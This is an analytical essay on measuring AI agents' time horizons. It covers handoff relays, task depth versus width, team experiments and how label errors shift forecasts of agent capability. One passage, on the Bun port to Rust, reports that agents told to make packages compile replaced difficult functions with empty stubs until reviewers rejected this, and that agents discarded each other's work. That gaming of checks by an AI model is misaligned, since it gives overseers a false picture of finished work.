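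### Handing a task over every ten minutes

Ratings of handoffs are guesses about what would happen if experts took turns. Ought, a research organization, had people take turns on programming problems between September and November 2018. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen it. Ought wanted to know whether people can solve complex problems by breaking them into pieces that each make sense without the rest, an idea called factored cognition.

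An early proposal for the game used a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The player has to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. The proposer expected to make little progress in ten minutes but gave 75% odds of solving the problem alone in five hours.

The relay teams solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player later described opening a ten-page record of everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, that player needed the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The player made the most progress when the notes named a specific next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

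An organizer judged that the experiment revealed little about factored cognition in general, because the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The experiment also did not test parallel work, since only one person worked on a problem at a time, so a relay could not shorten a wide task.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a relay depends on required state. Suppose each new player needs c minutes to catch up and has s minutes in all. Each turn then adds s − c minutes of progress, and work that takes one person t minutes takes the relay t × s/(s − c). For a five-hour problem (illustration):

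| Turn length | 2 minutes to catch up | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 h 15 min | 10 h | 25 h |
| 30 minutes | 5 h 21 min | 6 h | 6 h 49 min |
| 2 hours | 5 h 5 min | 5 h 13 min | 5 h 21 min |

The efficiency lost to handoffs shrinks quickly as turns get longer, so the poor efficiency of ten-minute turns is weak evidence about handing work over every few hours. Notes that grow with each handoff are a bigger problem than notes that are long but stay the same length. If catching up takes the first player no time and each later player 15 seconds longer than the one before, the fortieth player has almost none of the ten-minute turn left to work. The relay stalls after about three hours and 25 minutes of progress, so it never finishes a five-hour problem. A team can avoid this by spending some turns shortening the notes, and players on at least one problem came up with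 that strategy themselves.

The handoff factor in GPT-5.4's list gives each expert a tenth of the task's length, so the rating depends on the task's length as well as on how much the worker must remember. An expert gets 48 minutes of an eight-hour task but one minute of a ten-minute task. People can need more than a minute to read the instructions and work out how to submit an answer, so almost every short task should get a "no", even if the worker has little to remember. A fixed turn of, say, 30 minutes would make the ratings of long tasks easier to compare. The definition also doesn't limit how many experts may take a turn, so a grader could reasonably answer "yes" for a task that 40 experts would finish with four times the total work.

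A person who works alone for several days also hands work over, in a sense, when they return to it each morning. The same relay player compared the game to returning to a project after a break, when poor notes mean extra time and effort. If the player is right, people spend part of their time on METR's longest tasks working out where they left off. An agent has to do something similar when its history grows too long for the model to read at once and it continues from a summary.

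### Dividing a task takes work

Microtask programming is an attempt to make handoffs easy in ordinary software development. It splits the work on a bug fix or new feature into short, self-contained pieces, each with a specific objective. A job in a project's issue tracker can take a developer hours, but a microtask may take a worker less than 15 minutes and requires much less context.

Somebody has to create that independence. In the supplier tool, the programmer can write the seven importers in parallel only because the common record format already exists. Suppose an eight-hour task consists of 32 independent pieces of 15 minutes each, and one person who understands the whole has to write a five-minute description of every piece. The descriptions take 160 minutes. The last worker can't start until the last description is ready, so the team needs at least 175 minutes, and the total work grows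 from 8 hours to 10 hours and 40 minutes. The descriptions raise the team's minimum time from 3% to 36% of the time one expert would need. A rater would call the task parallelizable only if they overlooked the descriptions.

A solo baseline doesn't include time for dividing up the work, because one person doing all 32 pieces needs no written descriptions. A team-time rating that includes the time to write them is realistic for human teams, but it overstates the task's serial depth for a single agent. An agent that works through all the pieces in one session needs a description only when its memory of the task is no longer good enough.

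### Timing teams

Much of the experimental work on programmers working together concerns pair programming, in which two people write the same code at one computer. In a TU Wien thesis, *Investigating programming techniques in large scale*, Kitzler (2014) found that pairs took as long as individual programmers to finish their tasks, and so used twice as many person-hours. Earlier studies had disagreed about how efficient pairs are, and Kitzler thought more replications were needed.

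Equal times for one person and a pair of programmers give no information about a task's serial depth. If both take eight hours, the bound from parallel scheduling gives a lower limit of (8 − 4)/0.5 = 8 hours and an upper limit of 8 hours, which would make the task purely serial. But the lower limit holds only if nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start, and in pair programming both people work on the same step by design. An experiment on depth would have to let the team divide the work however it likes.

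A team of four would identify deep tasks well but measure very wide ones poorly. The ranges below assume perfect scheduling and no time lost to coordination (derived).

| Task | Team of four takes | Possible depth | Possible width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 separate faults | 2 h | 0 to 2 h | 4 or more |
| Supplier tool | 3 h | 1 h 20 min to 3 h | 2.7 to 6 |
| Chain of deductions | 8 h | 8 h | 1 |

Deep tasks also cost the most to test this way. At METR's basic rate of $100 an hour, one person costs $800 for any of the three tasks. A team of four costs $800 for the faults, $1,200 for the supplier tool and $3,200 for the deductions, where three of the four are paid to wait all day.

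Noise in completion times raises the cost further. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, according to METR. If team times are equally noisy, the ratio of one team's time to one person's time has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 4.7 of the true ratio, so one solo timing and one team timing aren't enough to distinguish a chain from the supplier tool. Narrowing that to a factor of 1.5 would take about 15 solo attempts and 15 team attempts (derived), which would cost $30,000 before bonuses for the supplier tool alone.

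Estimating γ doesn't require such precision for each task, because errors in the ratios partly average out across a suite. One team attempt at each of several dozen tasks would also show whether GPT-5.4's percentages are roughly right. The solo attempts used in the ratio must then be different from the ones used to set the task's human time. If one unusually slow person determined both, the task would look longer and wider than it is, agents would do better on it than its length predicts, and the regression would again produce a spurious negative γ.

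## Tasks where human time mispredicts agent success

Nobody has timed teams on METR's tasks, so the next place to look for an effect of depth is in tasks where agents do much better or worse than human time predicts. Depth could explain each case below, but so could required state, perception (whether the agent reads a screen or an image correctly), a specification that the agent can check its work against, or training on similar tasks.

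### Rebuilding programs from their behavior

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, is a benchmark in which agents rebuild 25 existing programs from scratch, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent can't see the original source code or use the internet, but it can run the original program on any input, read the documentation, study example tests, and run its own code against the visible tests without ending the session. It passes only if its program's output exactly matches the original's on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a program that only stores memorized answers fails.

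Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but nobody has timed one. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so the benchmark counts gotree as unsolved. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs. The benchmark's release, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

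How badly human time mispredicts the gotree result depends on the estimate of human time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique of METR's suite, says Epoch AI had announced in April that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of the same size. The table gives success rates derived from that model's published horizon and METR's average slope, assuming a 40-hour week.

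| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Task takes people 2 weeks | Task takes people 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (the estimate) | 16% | 3% |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 46% | 12% |

One near-perfect result is surprising if people need 17 weeks for the task, but not very surprising if they need two. METR, at least, thinks that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own suite. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, the post that reported the near-null analysis of task factors, quotes two reasons METR has suggested. MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that the agent can check, and AI companies may already train their models on similar tasks.

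The first reason fits the design well. The agent can look up anything the new program should do in the original instead of remembering it, which lowers the required state. The visible tests show which parts are wrong while the agent can still fix them. In the step model described earlier, a check that caught 90% of errors made an agent's half-life about nine times as long. The same factor would extend a 12-hour horizon to more than 100 hours, enough for the two-week estimate but not for the 17-week one.

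Training is harder to rule out. The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on some that showed signs of memorization. That is evidence against recall of the code itself, but METR's point is about practice on tasks of the same kind. The benchmark allows a partial test of this because agents on its leaderboard write each program in two languages, usually Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is not. The program, its specification and its dependencies are the same in both versions, so a gap between the two scores would come mostly from how much the model has practiced each language.

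Width could also be part of the explanation. Gotree's commands probably share code for reading and storing data but are otherwise fairly independent (conjecture). Suppose the shared code is 10% of the work and 40 commands split the rest equally. The serial depth is then 0.1 + 0.9/40, or about 12% of the total work, which is 10 hours if the task takes a human two weeks and 83 hours if it takes 17. If depth alone determined success and METR's suite contained only chains, Opus 4.6 would succeed 54% of the time at 10 hours and 16% at 83 hours (illustration). Like the checks, width could explain the result only if the low estimate of human time is about right. Epoch AI also points out that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program and can't translate it piece by piece, which suggests that the commands depend on each other more than this calculation assumes.

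Anyone could test these explanations against each other, because Epoch AI has released 22 of the 25 programs. They could estimate how much of each program is shared code, take away the test tool, or limit how often the agent may run the original. The results wouldn't transfer directly to METR's horizons, though. In a reply to the same critique, a METR employee wrote that MirrorCode was less representative of the current suite's tasks, and that models seemed to have partly saturated it during development.

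### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

MirrorCode agents work alone, whereas *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a single engineer directing up to 64 agents at once. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, for around $165,000 in computing. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

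Most of the work was wide, but the stages had to come in order:

| Stage | What the agents could do in parallel |
|---|---|
| Write a guide for translating Zig patterns and a list of how long each piece of memory must last | analyze separate files for the list |
| Translate three files as a trial, then all 1,448 | translate separate files |
| Fix about 16,000 compiler errors | fix separate packages |
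| Make the program's commands run | fix separate failures |
| Pass the test suite on six platforms | fix separate test files |

The guide and the list kept the required state small, because an agent translating one file could look up decisions it would otherwise have had to infer from the rest of the program. Coupling still caused problems. About two minutes into the main translation, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that hid or discarded each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. The agents also could not divide up the compiler errors until circular dependencies between parts of the program were removed, which took two more workflows.

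The agents had many quick checks on their work. The compiler listed errors by file, and Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million assertions, worked unchanged on the new version because it was written in TypeScript. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The work went wrong where checks were loose. When told to make every package compile, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. They stopped after Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject long comments that excused workarounds. After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions that the tests had missed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. One occurred because Rust's release builds deleted an assertion along with the useful function call inside it.

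Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or 6,000 hours at 2,000 working hours each (derived). No part of the job has a timed human baseline. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. One outside check supports his claim that the port is in use. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the version number of the then-unreleased Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

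The port can't serve as a data point for a time horizon, because Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed them when they went wrong. It does put an upper limit on depth, since the agents finished the longest chain of dependent steps within those 11 days, even with the time that they and Sumner lost to false starts. The port took days rather than months because agents could do much of the work in parallel, and the tests explain why so much of it was correct. Sumner doesn't describe an equally long job with checks as good but only a single chain of steps, so we can't estimate from his account how much depth would have hurt the agents' performance.

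### Ten files of comments

In the opposite case, agents failed a task that people find short. An issue from METR's repository asked for comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. None of the early-2025 models that Kwa and colleagues tried had a successful run on it.

The most likely causes of this failure are the state that the task requires agents to track and its vague specification. Even the contractor didn't get full marks. Depth can't explain the failure, and if width helped agents enough to outweigh everything else, they would have found this task easy. The task doesn't involve perception, and commented code is among the most common material in language models' training data.

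The failures are also less surprising when the task is labeled with the contractor's time of 93 minutes instead of the maintainer's five minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of that period, had a published horizon of 59 minutes. With METR's average slope, its predicted success is 89% on a five-minute task and 40% on a 93-minute one (derived). Repeated runs of one agent on one task usually agree, so failing every time is an ordinary result if the predicted success is 40%, but a bad miss if it is 89%. The task is therefore mainly a case in which the maintainer's time mispredicts the success of an agent that knows as little about the code as the contractor did.

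Newer models have long superseded these agents. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon about 12 times as long and a predicted success rate of 85% on a 93-minute task, but no published rerun shows whether the maintainers would accept its comments.

### The same method in other fields

In 2025, METR fitted its curve to published scores on nine benchmarks outside its own suite. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld, where the agent operates a desktop from images of the screen, and WebArena, which consists of tasks on websites. The scores date from about March 2025, so the absolute horizons are out of date.

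Perception errors could produce a gap of this size without any difference in depth. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent misplaces 2% of its mouse clicks and never recovers. Its half-life is 34 clicks, which is less than two minutes of human time if a person clicks every three seconds. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise the half-life to about 35 minutes, about 20 times as long, on the same tasks. A task that takes a person little time can still give an agent many chances to fail if each action takes the person only a moment.

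The OSWorld paper attributes 75% of failed examples to inaccurate clicks. If all those failures became successes, an agent that succeeded on 40% of tasks would reach 85%, and its horizon would grow about twelvefold at the slope METR assumed for OSWorld. Starting from 20% success, the horizon would grow about 25-fold (both derived). Clicking errors alone might therefore account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because some of those runs would have failed later for another reason. METR doubted that mouse errors explained the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it. Thomas Kwa's later note for METR again lists poor perception as an example of a cause, and adds a more physical example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes on making coffee in the real world.

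The human time labels could also explain some of the gap. For OSWorld, METR took human times from the lengths of recorded demonstrations and divided them by the human success rate of 72%. Someone demonstrating a task may already know which menus to open, and would then finish faster than the newcomers METR times on its own tasks (conjecture). METR also had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it could not estimate how steeply success falls with task length and assumed the average slope from its own suite. METR thinks this method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

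On some benchmarks, human time or a stand-in for it barely predicted success. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, each doubling of task length reduced the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. The average reduction on METR's own suite is 0.6. This rule makes sense for computing horizons, but it limits METR's comparison to fields where length predicts success, so agreement among those fields can't show that length predicts success in general.

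Video question answering is one area where human time failed to predict agent success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that decline and found that success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. The model would therefore seem to have a time horizon of more than 16 hours, on a task that mostly consists of finding a few moments in a recording. METR then ran GPT-4o mini on CG-Bench, which lists the length of the footage needed to answer each of its 3,000 questions. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that the number of basic steps doesn't grow with the length of the video.

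This is the pattern to expect when tasks get longer without getting deeper. But video length isn't the same as human completion time, since a viewer can skip ahead, and METR could find no timings of people answering these questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is a cleaner example because METR had human times for it. Success seemed to depend strongly on how long people took for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, but hardly at all for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. Strong models get most of the questions right whatever their length, so their remaining failures may come from gaps in knowledge or wrong answer keys. METR proposed further analysis to check for wrong answer keys. Depth is an unlikely cause, since success on the same questions depended much more on human time for one model than for the other.

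SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, lists a price for each task instead of a human completion time. OpenAI's o1 was not significantly less successful on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. This surprised METR, because the jobs need similar skills to its own software tasks, and price should roughly track an engineer's hours. In January 2026, Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

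Price may have predicted agents' success on SWE-Lancer poorly because it is a noisy measure of hours. Clients also pay for urgency, and they may misjudge how long a job will take. If hours account for only 40% of the variation in the logarithm of price, a true decline of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of hours would show up as 0.24 per doubling of price, just below METR's cutoff (derived). Depth could also explain the result. Clients pay for total work, so price would predict little if expensive jobs were mostly wide and agents' success depended on depth. Nobody has published the hours or the depth of the SWE-Lancer jobs, so we can't tell which explanation is right. METR's analysis had no human times for these jobs, so the result doesn't show that human time fails to predict success on freelance work.

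### Teams of agents on parallel and sequential work

The most controlled evidence on task shape comes from experiments that give the same job to one agent and to a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tools and instructions stayed the same, and each team shared roughly the number of reasoning rounds that the single agent had to itself. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralized team, one agent assigns and reviews the work. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the work with each other, and a hybrid team combines review with discussion.

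| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | −39% | −70% |

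The run records suggest that the two extremes differ in how well the work divides among agents. In a finance task, one agent studied news and regulation, another studied company filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations, while a single agent went through its sources one at a time and covered too few of them. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall, with each step depending on the one before. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, though looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could see the inventory. The team spent its budget on messages about work that only one agent needed to do.

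Kim and colleagues conclude that sequential dependence decides whether a team of agents helps, but their own measure of it doesn't separate the benchmarks where teams helped from those where they didn't. Their complexity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to capture sequential interdependence and difficulty, was 0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft. They based the conclusion on reading the run records after seeing which teams had done well.

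Other columns of the table help rule out the main alternative explanation, that teams do better where a single agent does badly. In the researchers' regression, adding agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks. But Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench have nearly the same single-agent success, and teams gained enormously on one and hardly at all on the other. PlanCraft and Workbench also have similar single-agent success, and team scores collapsed only on PlanCraft. These pairs differ in more than task shape, since Workbench gives agents 16 tools and PlanCraft far fewer, but a low single-agent score clearly isn't enough for teams to gain. The losses on SWE-bench Verified are too small to interpret, because the best team scored only one percentage point below the single agent and every model attempted the same 20 tasks.

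In the same study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, by one estimate from the run records, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams, where one agent reviewed the others' work. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share for a single agent. Error amplification had no significant effect on success in a regression that included the other coordination measures. Those measures also added little to the prediction. A model with only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out data, and the full model explained 37.3%.

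These experiments are limited as evidence about time horizons because they measure how dividing a task among agents affects performance, not how hard the task is for one agent. A single agent did better on the sequential planning tasks (57%) than on the divisible finance tasks (35%). This is weak evidence that depth makes tasks easier, because the planning tasks took only a few steps and the researchers didn't match the benchmarks for human time. In a fair comparison, γ could be positive or negative.

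Teams show that the software around a model can help it succeed on wide tasks. A scaffold that divides the work would raise an agent's horizon on those tasks and could lower it on chains. METR has tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in place of its own scaffold and found no significant difference, according to the reply to the critique of its suite. We would expect this if dividing the work helps on few of METR's tasks, but it would also happen if those tools mostly ran one agent at a time (conjecture).

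The useful size of a team has a limit even on divisible work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which growing numbers of agents built web applications. Each agent processed the least text when there were about eight agents. Total use kept rising with larger teams, as coordination took up more of the work. The experiment did not measure success, and per-agent use would fall at first even if coordination required a lot of text, because the agents share a fixed amount of work. Sumner ran eight times as many agents on Bun, but he had 1,448 files to divide among them and a written guide that answered many questions they would otherwise have had to ask each other. The best team size probably grows with a task's width and shrinks with its coupling (conjecture), so an optimum found on one kind of application is unlikely to hold for another.

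## How far the mixing shifts reported horizons and forecasts

Forecasters usually care more about the trend in time horizons than about any one agent's horizon. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the frontier horizon and read off the date at which it reaches a target, such as a month of human work. If human time mixes wide and deep work, the error in that date depends on whether the mixing lengthens every horizon by the same factor or some more than others.

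### Fixed errors and changing errors

If the horizon is h hours today and doubles every d months, it reaches a target of H hours after

T = d × log₂(H/h) months

If every reported horizon is k times too long for the kind of work a forecaster has in mind, the target arrives d × log₂ k months later than forecast, where d is the doubling time in months. This delay is the same for near and distant targets. If instead the true doubling time is m times the reported one, the whole wait is m times as long, so the delay grows with the distance to the target.

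Kwa and colleagues worked through an example with a target horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, was eight doublings short. With a doubling time of 218 days, the trend would reach the target 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years.

Depth can cause either kind of error. As explained earlier, an equal share of deep work at every task length gives a fixed error. If the share changes with task length, so that log(D/t) = a + b log t on average, setting p to 50% in the extended formula gives the reported horizon t*:

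log t* = (β log h + γa) / (β − γb)

Let h be the horizon on pure chains. Each time h doubles, the reported horizon doubles β/(β − γb) times. With the invented values from earlier, γ = −0.5β and b = −0.25, a task 16 times as long has half the share of its work on the longest chain. The reported horizon then doubles 1.14 times each time h doubles, so a reported doubling time of 4 months corresponds to 4.6 months on pure chains. If longer tasks instead have a larger share of their work on the longest chain (b = +0.25, also invented), it corresponds to 3.6 months.

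### From 16 hours to a month of work

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite is unreliable above 16 hours, and 167 hours is 3.4 doublings beyond that. The table uses doubling times of four months, roughly the recent rate, and seven months, roughly the rate since 2019. The last column assumes that the agent's horizon on deep work is a quarter of the reported one, as in the earlier example with equal numbers of wide and deep tasks.

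| Doubling time | Reported horizon reaches 167 hours after | Horizon on deep work reaches 167 hours after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 21.5 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 38 months |

The fourfold gap delays the forecast date by 8 months at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. The choice of doubling time matters more, changing the wait by about 10 months without the gap and 16 months with it. These waits are calculated, and nobody has measured the fourfold gap. The delay applies only to month-long jobs that are mostly deep. For a job with the same mix of work as METR's suite, the reported horizon needs no correction for depth.

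Press reports on METR's November 2026 update put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about 40 hours, or one working week. A working month is two doublings from there, which would take 8 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. The fourfold gap still adds 8 or 14 months, which now at least doubles the wait because the target is closer.

The two kinds of error can also occur together. Suppose a one-minute task is a pure chain, and the share of work on the longest chain falls with length as in the example with b = −0.25. A 16-hour task then has 18% of its work on the longest chain, and an agent with a reported horizon of 16 hours has a horizon of only 6.8 hours on pure chains. If the reported horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 167 hours after 13.5 months, but the horizon on chains takes 21 months. The lower starting point causes 5 months of the delay, and the slower growth causes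 2.6. For a target of 2,000 hours, about a person-year, the lower starting point still adds 5 months, but the slower growth adds 4.7. All these figures are derived from invented values.

METR found that success rose by about the same amount on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that a property such as messiness need not change the trend. Nobody has made the same comparison for deep and wide tasks.

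### A label error that probably changed a trend

In one well-documented case, an error that depended on task length probably distorted a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues checked their main result by computing horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to large open-source projects. Among models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and every 143 days on METR's own tasks.

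The human times on SWE-bench Verified are estimates. Annotators sorted each task into one of four time ranges, based on how long they thought it would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues converted each range into a single number and compared two of these numbers with the times of contractors who didn't know the code.

| Annotators' range | Time label | Contractors' average time |
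|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 32.9 min |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 131.6 min |

The contractors took eight times as long as the labels said on the easiest tasks, but close to the labeled time on the harder ones. The likely reason, which METR gave in its announcement of the paper, is that the labels leave out the time spent getting to know the code, which is much of the time on a short task but only a small part of it on a long one.

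This error lowered weaker models' horizons more because those horizons are close to the length of the short tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The horizon therefore grew about 62-fold from Claude 3 Opus to o1 on SWE-bench Verified and sixfold on METR's tasks (derived).

The label error is large enough to explain that difference. Converting the annotators' times into contractors' times with a power law through the table's two rows shrinks the 62-fold growth to about fivefold (derived). This correction is rough, because METR timed only six tasks, and the four easy ones took contractors between 8 and 84 minutes. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the labels likely made the trend steeper, but didn't claim that the labels explain the whole gap.

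The missing time is mostly time spent acquiring required state, not a measure of depth, but treating wide and deep work alike would distort a trend by the same mechanism. Depth would have to vary strongly with length to distort the trend as much. The label error changes by a factor of about 8 between the two rows of the table. Over the same range of lengths, the gap between the reported horizon and the horizon on chains changes by a factor of only 1.5 in the example with b = −0.25 (derived).

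### Few measured times at the long end

An error that grows with task length would be hard to notice among the longest tasks in METR's suite, where METR has timed the fewest people. In the original suite, six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more (43%) had measured human times. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only five of 31 such tasks (16%) did. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

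Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a March 2026 post by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports 19 tasks longer than eight hours, again with five measured times. The other 12 are probably rated at exactly eight hours (conjecture). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 in at least one of its six runs and four in every run. It failed every run on only five, so the data barely limit how long its horizon could be.

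In METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa reported that Tom Cunningham, also at METR, worries that if METR systematically overestimates or underestimates the length of long tasks, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Kwa expects that even an error correlated with length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, mainly because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, adding random noise to the human times had little effect on the forecast, but that noise was independent of length.

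Kwa and Cunningham can both be right because they describe different periods. The table compares the first and last models of each period, assuming that inflated labels double Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

| Period | Doublings | Doubling time | Doubling time without the inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14.4 | 5.8 months | 6.3 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 3.7 | 3.1 months | 4.2 months |

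The twofold inflation shortens the doubling time by 7% over seven years but by 27% over the last year (derived). These figures use only two models per period and won't match METR's fitted trends exactly. The choice of period matters because extrapolating the recent trend relies much more on the long tasks, whose labels are mostly estimates, than extrapolating from 2019 does.

The two trends give very different forecasts even over a single year. Cotra started from a horizon of five hours at the beginning of 2026 and calculated that it would reach about 16 hours by the end of the year on the long-run trend, 43 hours on the trend since 2024, and 54 hours on the trend during 2025 alone.

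Nobody knows whether the long time labels are too short or too long, because dropping failed attempts shortens them and noise probably lengthens the longest ones. Because failed attempts are dropped, Kwa and colleagues thought METR may be underestimating the pace of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the people METR timed on longer tasks tended to be more skilled, which would also shorten those labels.

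The measured trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models released since 2024. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. On the trend since 2023, growth from 16 to 167 hours would take 18 months at the old doubling time and 15 at the new one (derived), with no change in the models.

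The much longer tasks in METR's November update make it possible to measure stronger agents, but the newest part of the trend relies even more on estimated labels.

### METR's test of its own assumptions

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depend on its modeling choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours was then the longest and the most sensitive to assumptions. The last column converts each change into a delay, assuming a four-month doubling time (derived).

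| Change in the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 12 hours falls to 9 | 1.7 months |
| Use other reasonable curves | up to 35% shorter | up to 2.5 months |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 40% shorter | 2.9 months |
| Cap human times at eight hours | 10–15% shorter | 0.6–0.9 months |
| Correct for noise in human times | 36% shorter | 2.6 months |

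The first change makes the agent look better on short tasks but shortens its horizon. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by flattening. A flatter curve crosses 50% later, so failures on very short tasks lengthen the horizon. The fit has no data beyond 30 hours to counteract this.

To correct for noise in the human times, METR used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which meant adding more noise, measuring how much longer the horizon became, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the human times already contain, the horizon stayed the same in some simulations and increased by 150% in others. For frontier models, METR couldn't rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%, which corresponds to a delay of up to 5.3 months (derived).

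The correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it changes the trend as well as the latest point. Applying it to Claude Opus 4.6 but not to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raises the doubling time between them from 3.1 to 3.7 months (derived). The error varies with model generation because the newest models' horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite, whose labels are probably too long.

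All of these delays are shorter than the 8 months that would result from a hypothetical fourfold gap between the reported horizon and the horizon on deep work. But METR's analysis couldn't detect such a gap, because it only compared ways of fitting the same tasks with human time as the single predictor. METR names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty and calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty. It hasn't yet tried to model how hard a task is for agents separately from how long it takes people, and a term for depth would belong in such a model.

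The effect of leaving out the public tasks suggests how much a few tasks of one kind can matter. It came almost entirely from RE-Bench, where the agent tries to improve a score as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at turning a small language model into a chatbot, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three other RE-Bench tasks, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR suspects that Claude Opus 4.6 is simply strong at optimization, an ability specific to one kind of work that accounts for about five hours of the model's overall horizon.

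METR also found that fitting one slope for all agents predicted results on unseen task families better than fitting a separate slope for each. A regression that includes depth could therefore use one β and one γ for all agents, which would leave more data for estimating the effect of depth.

### Whether a month of work is one long task

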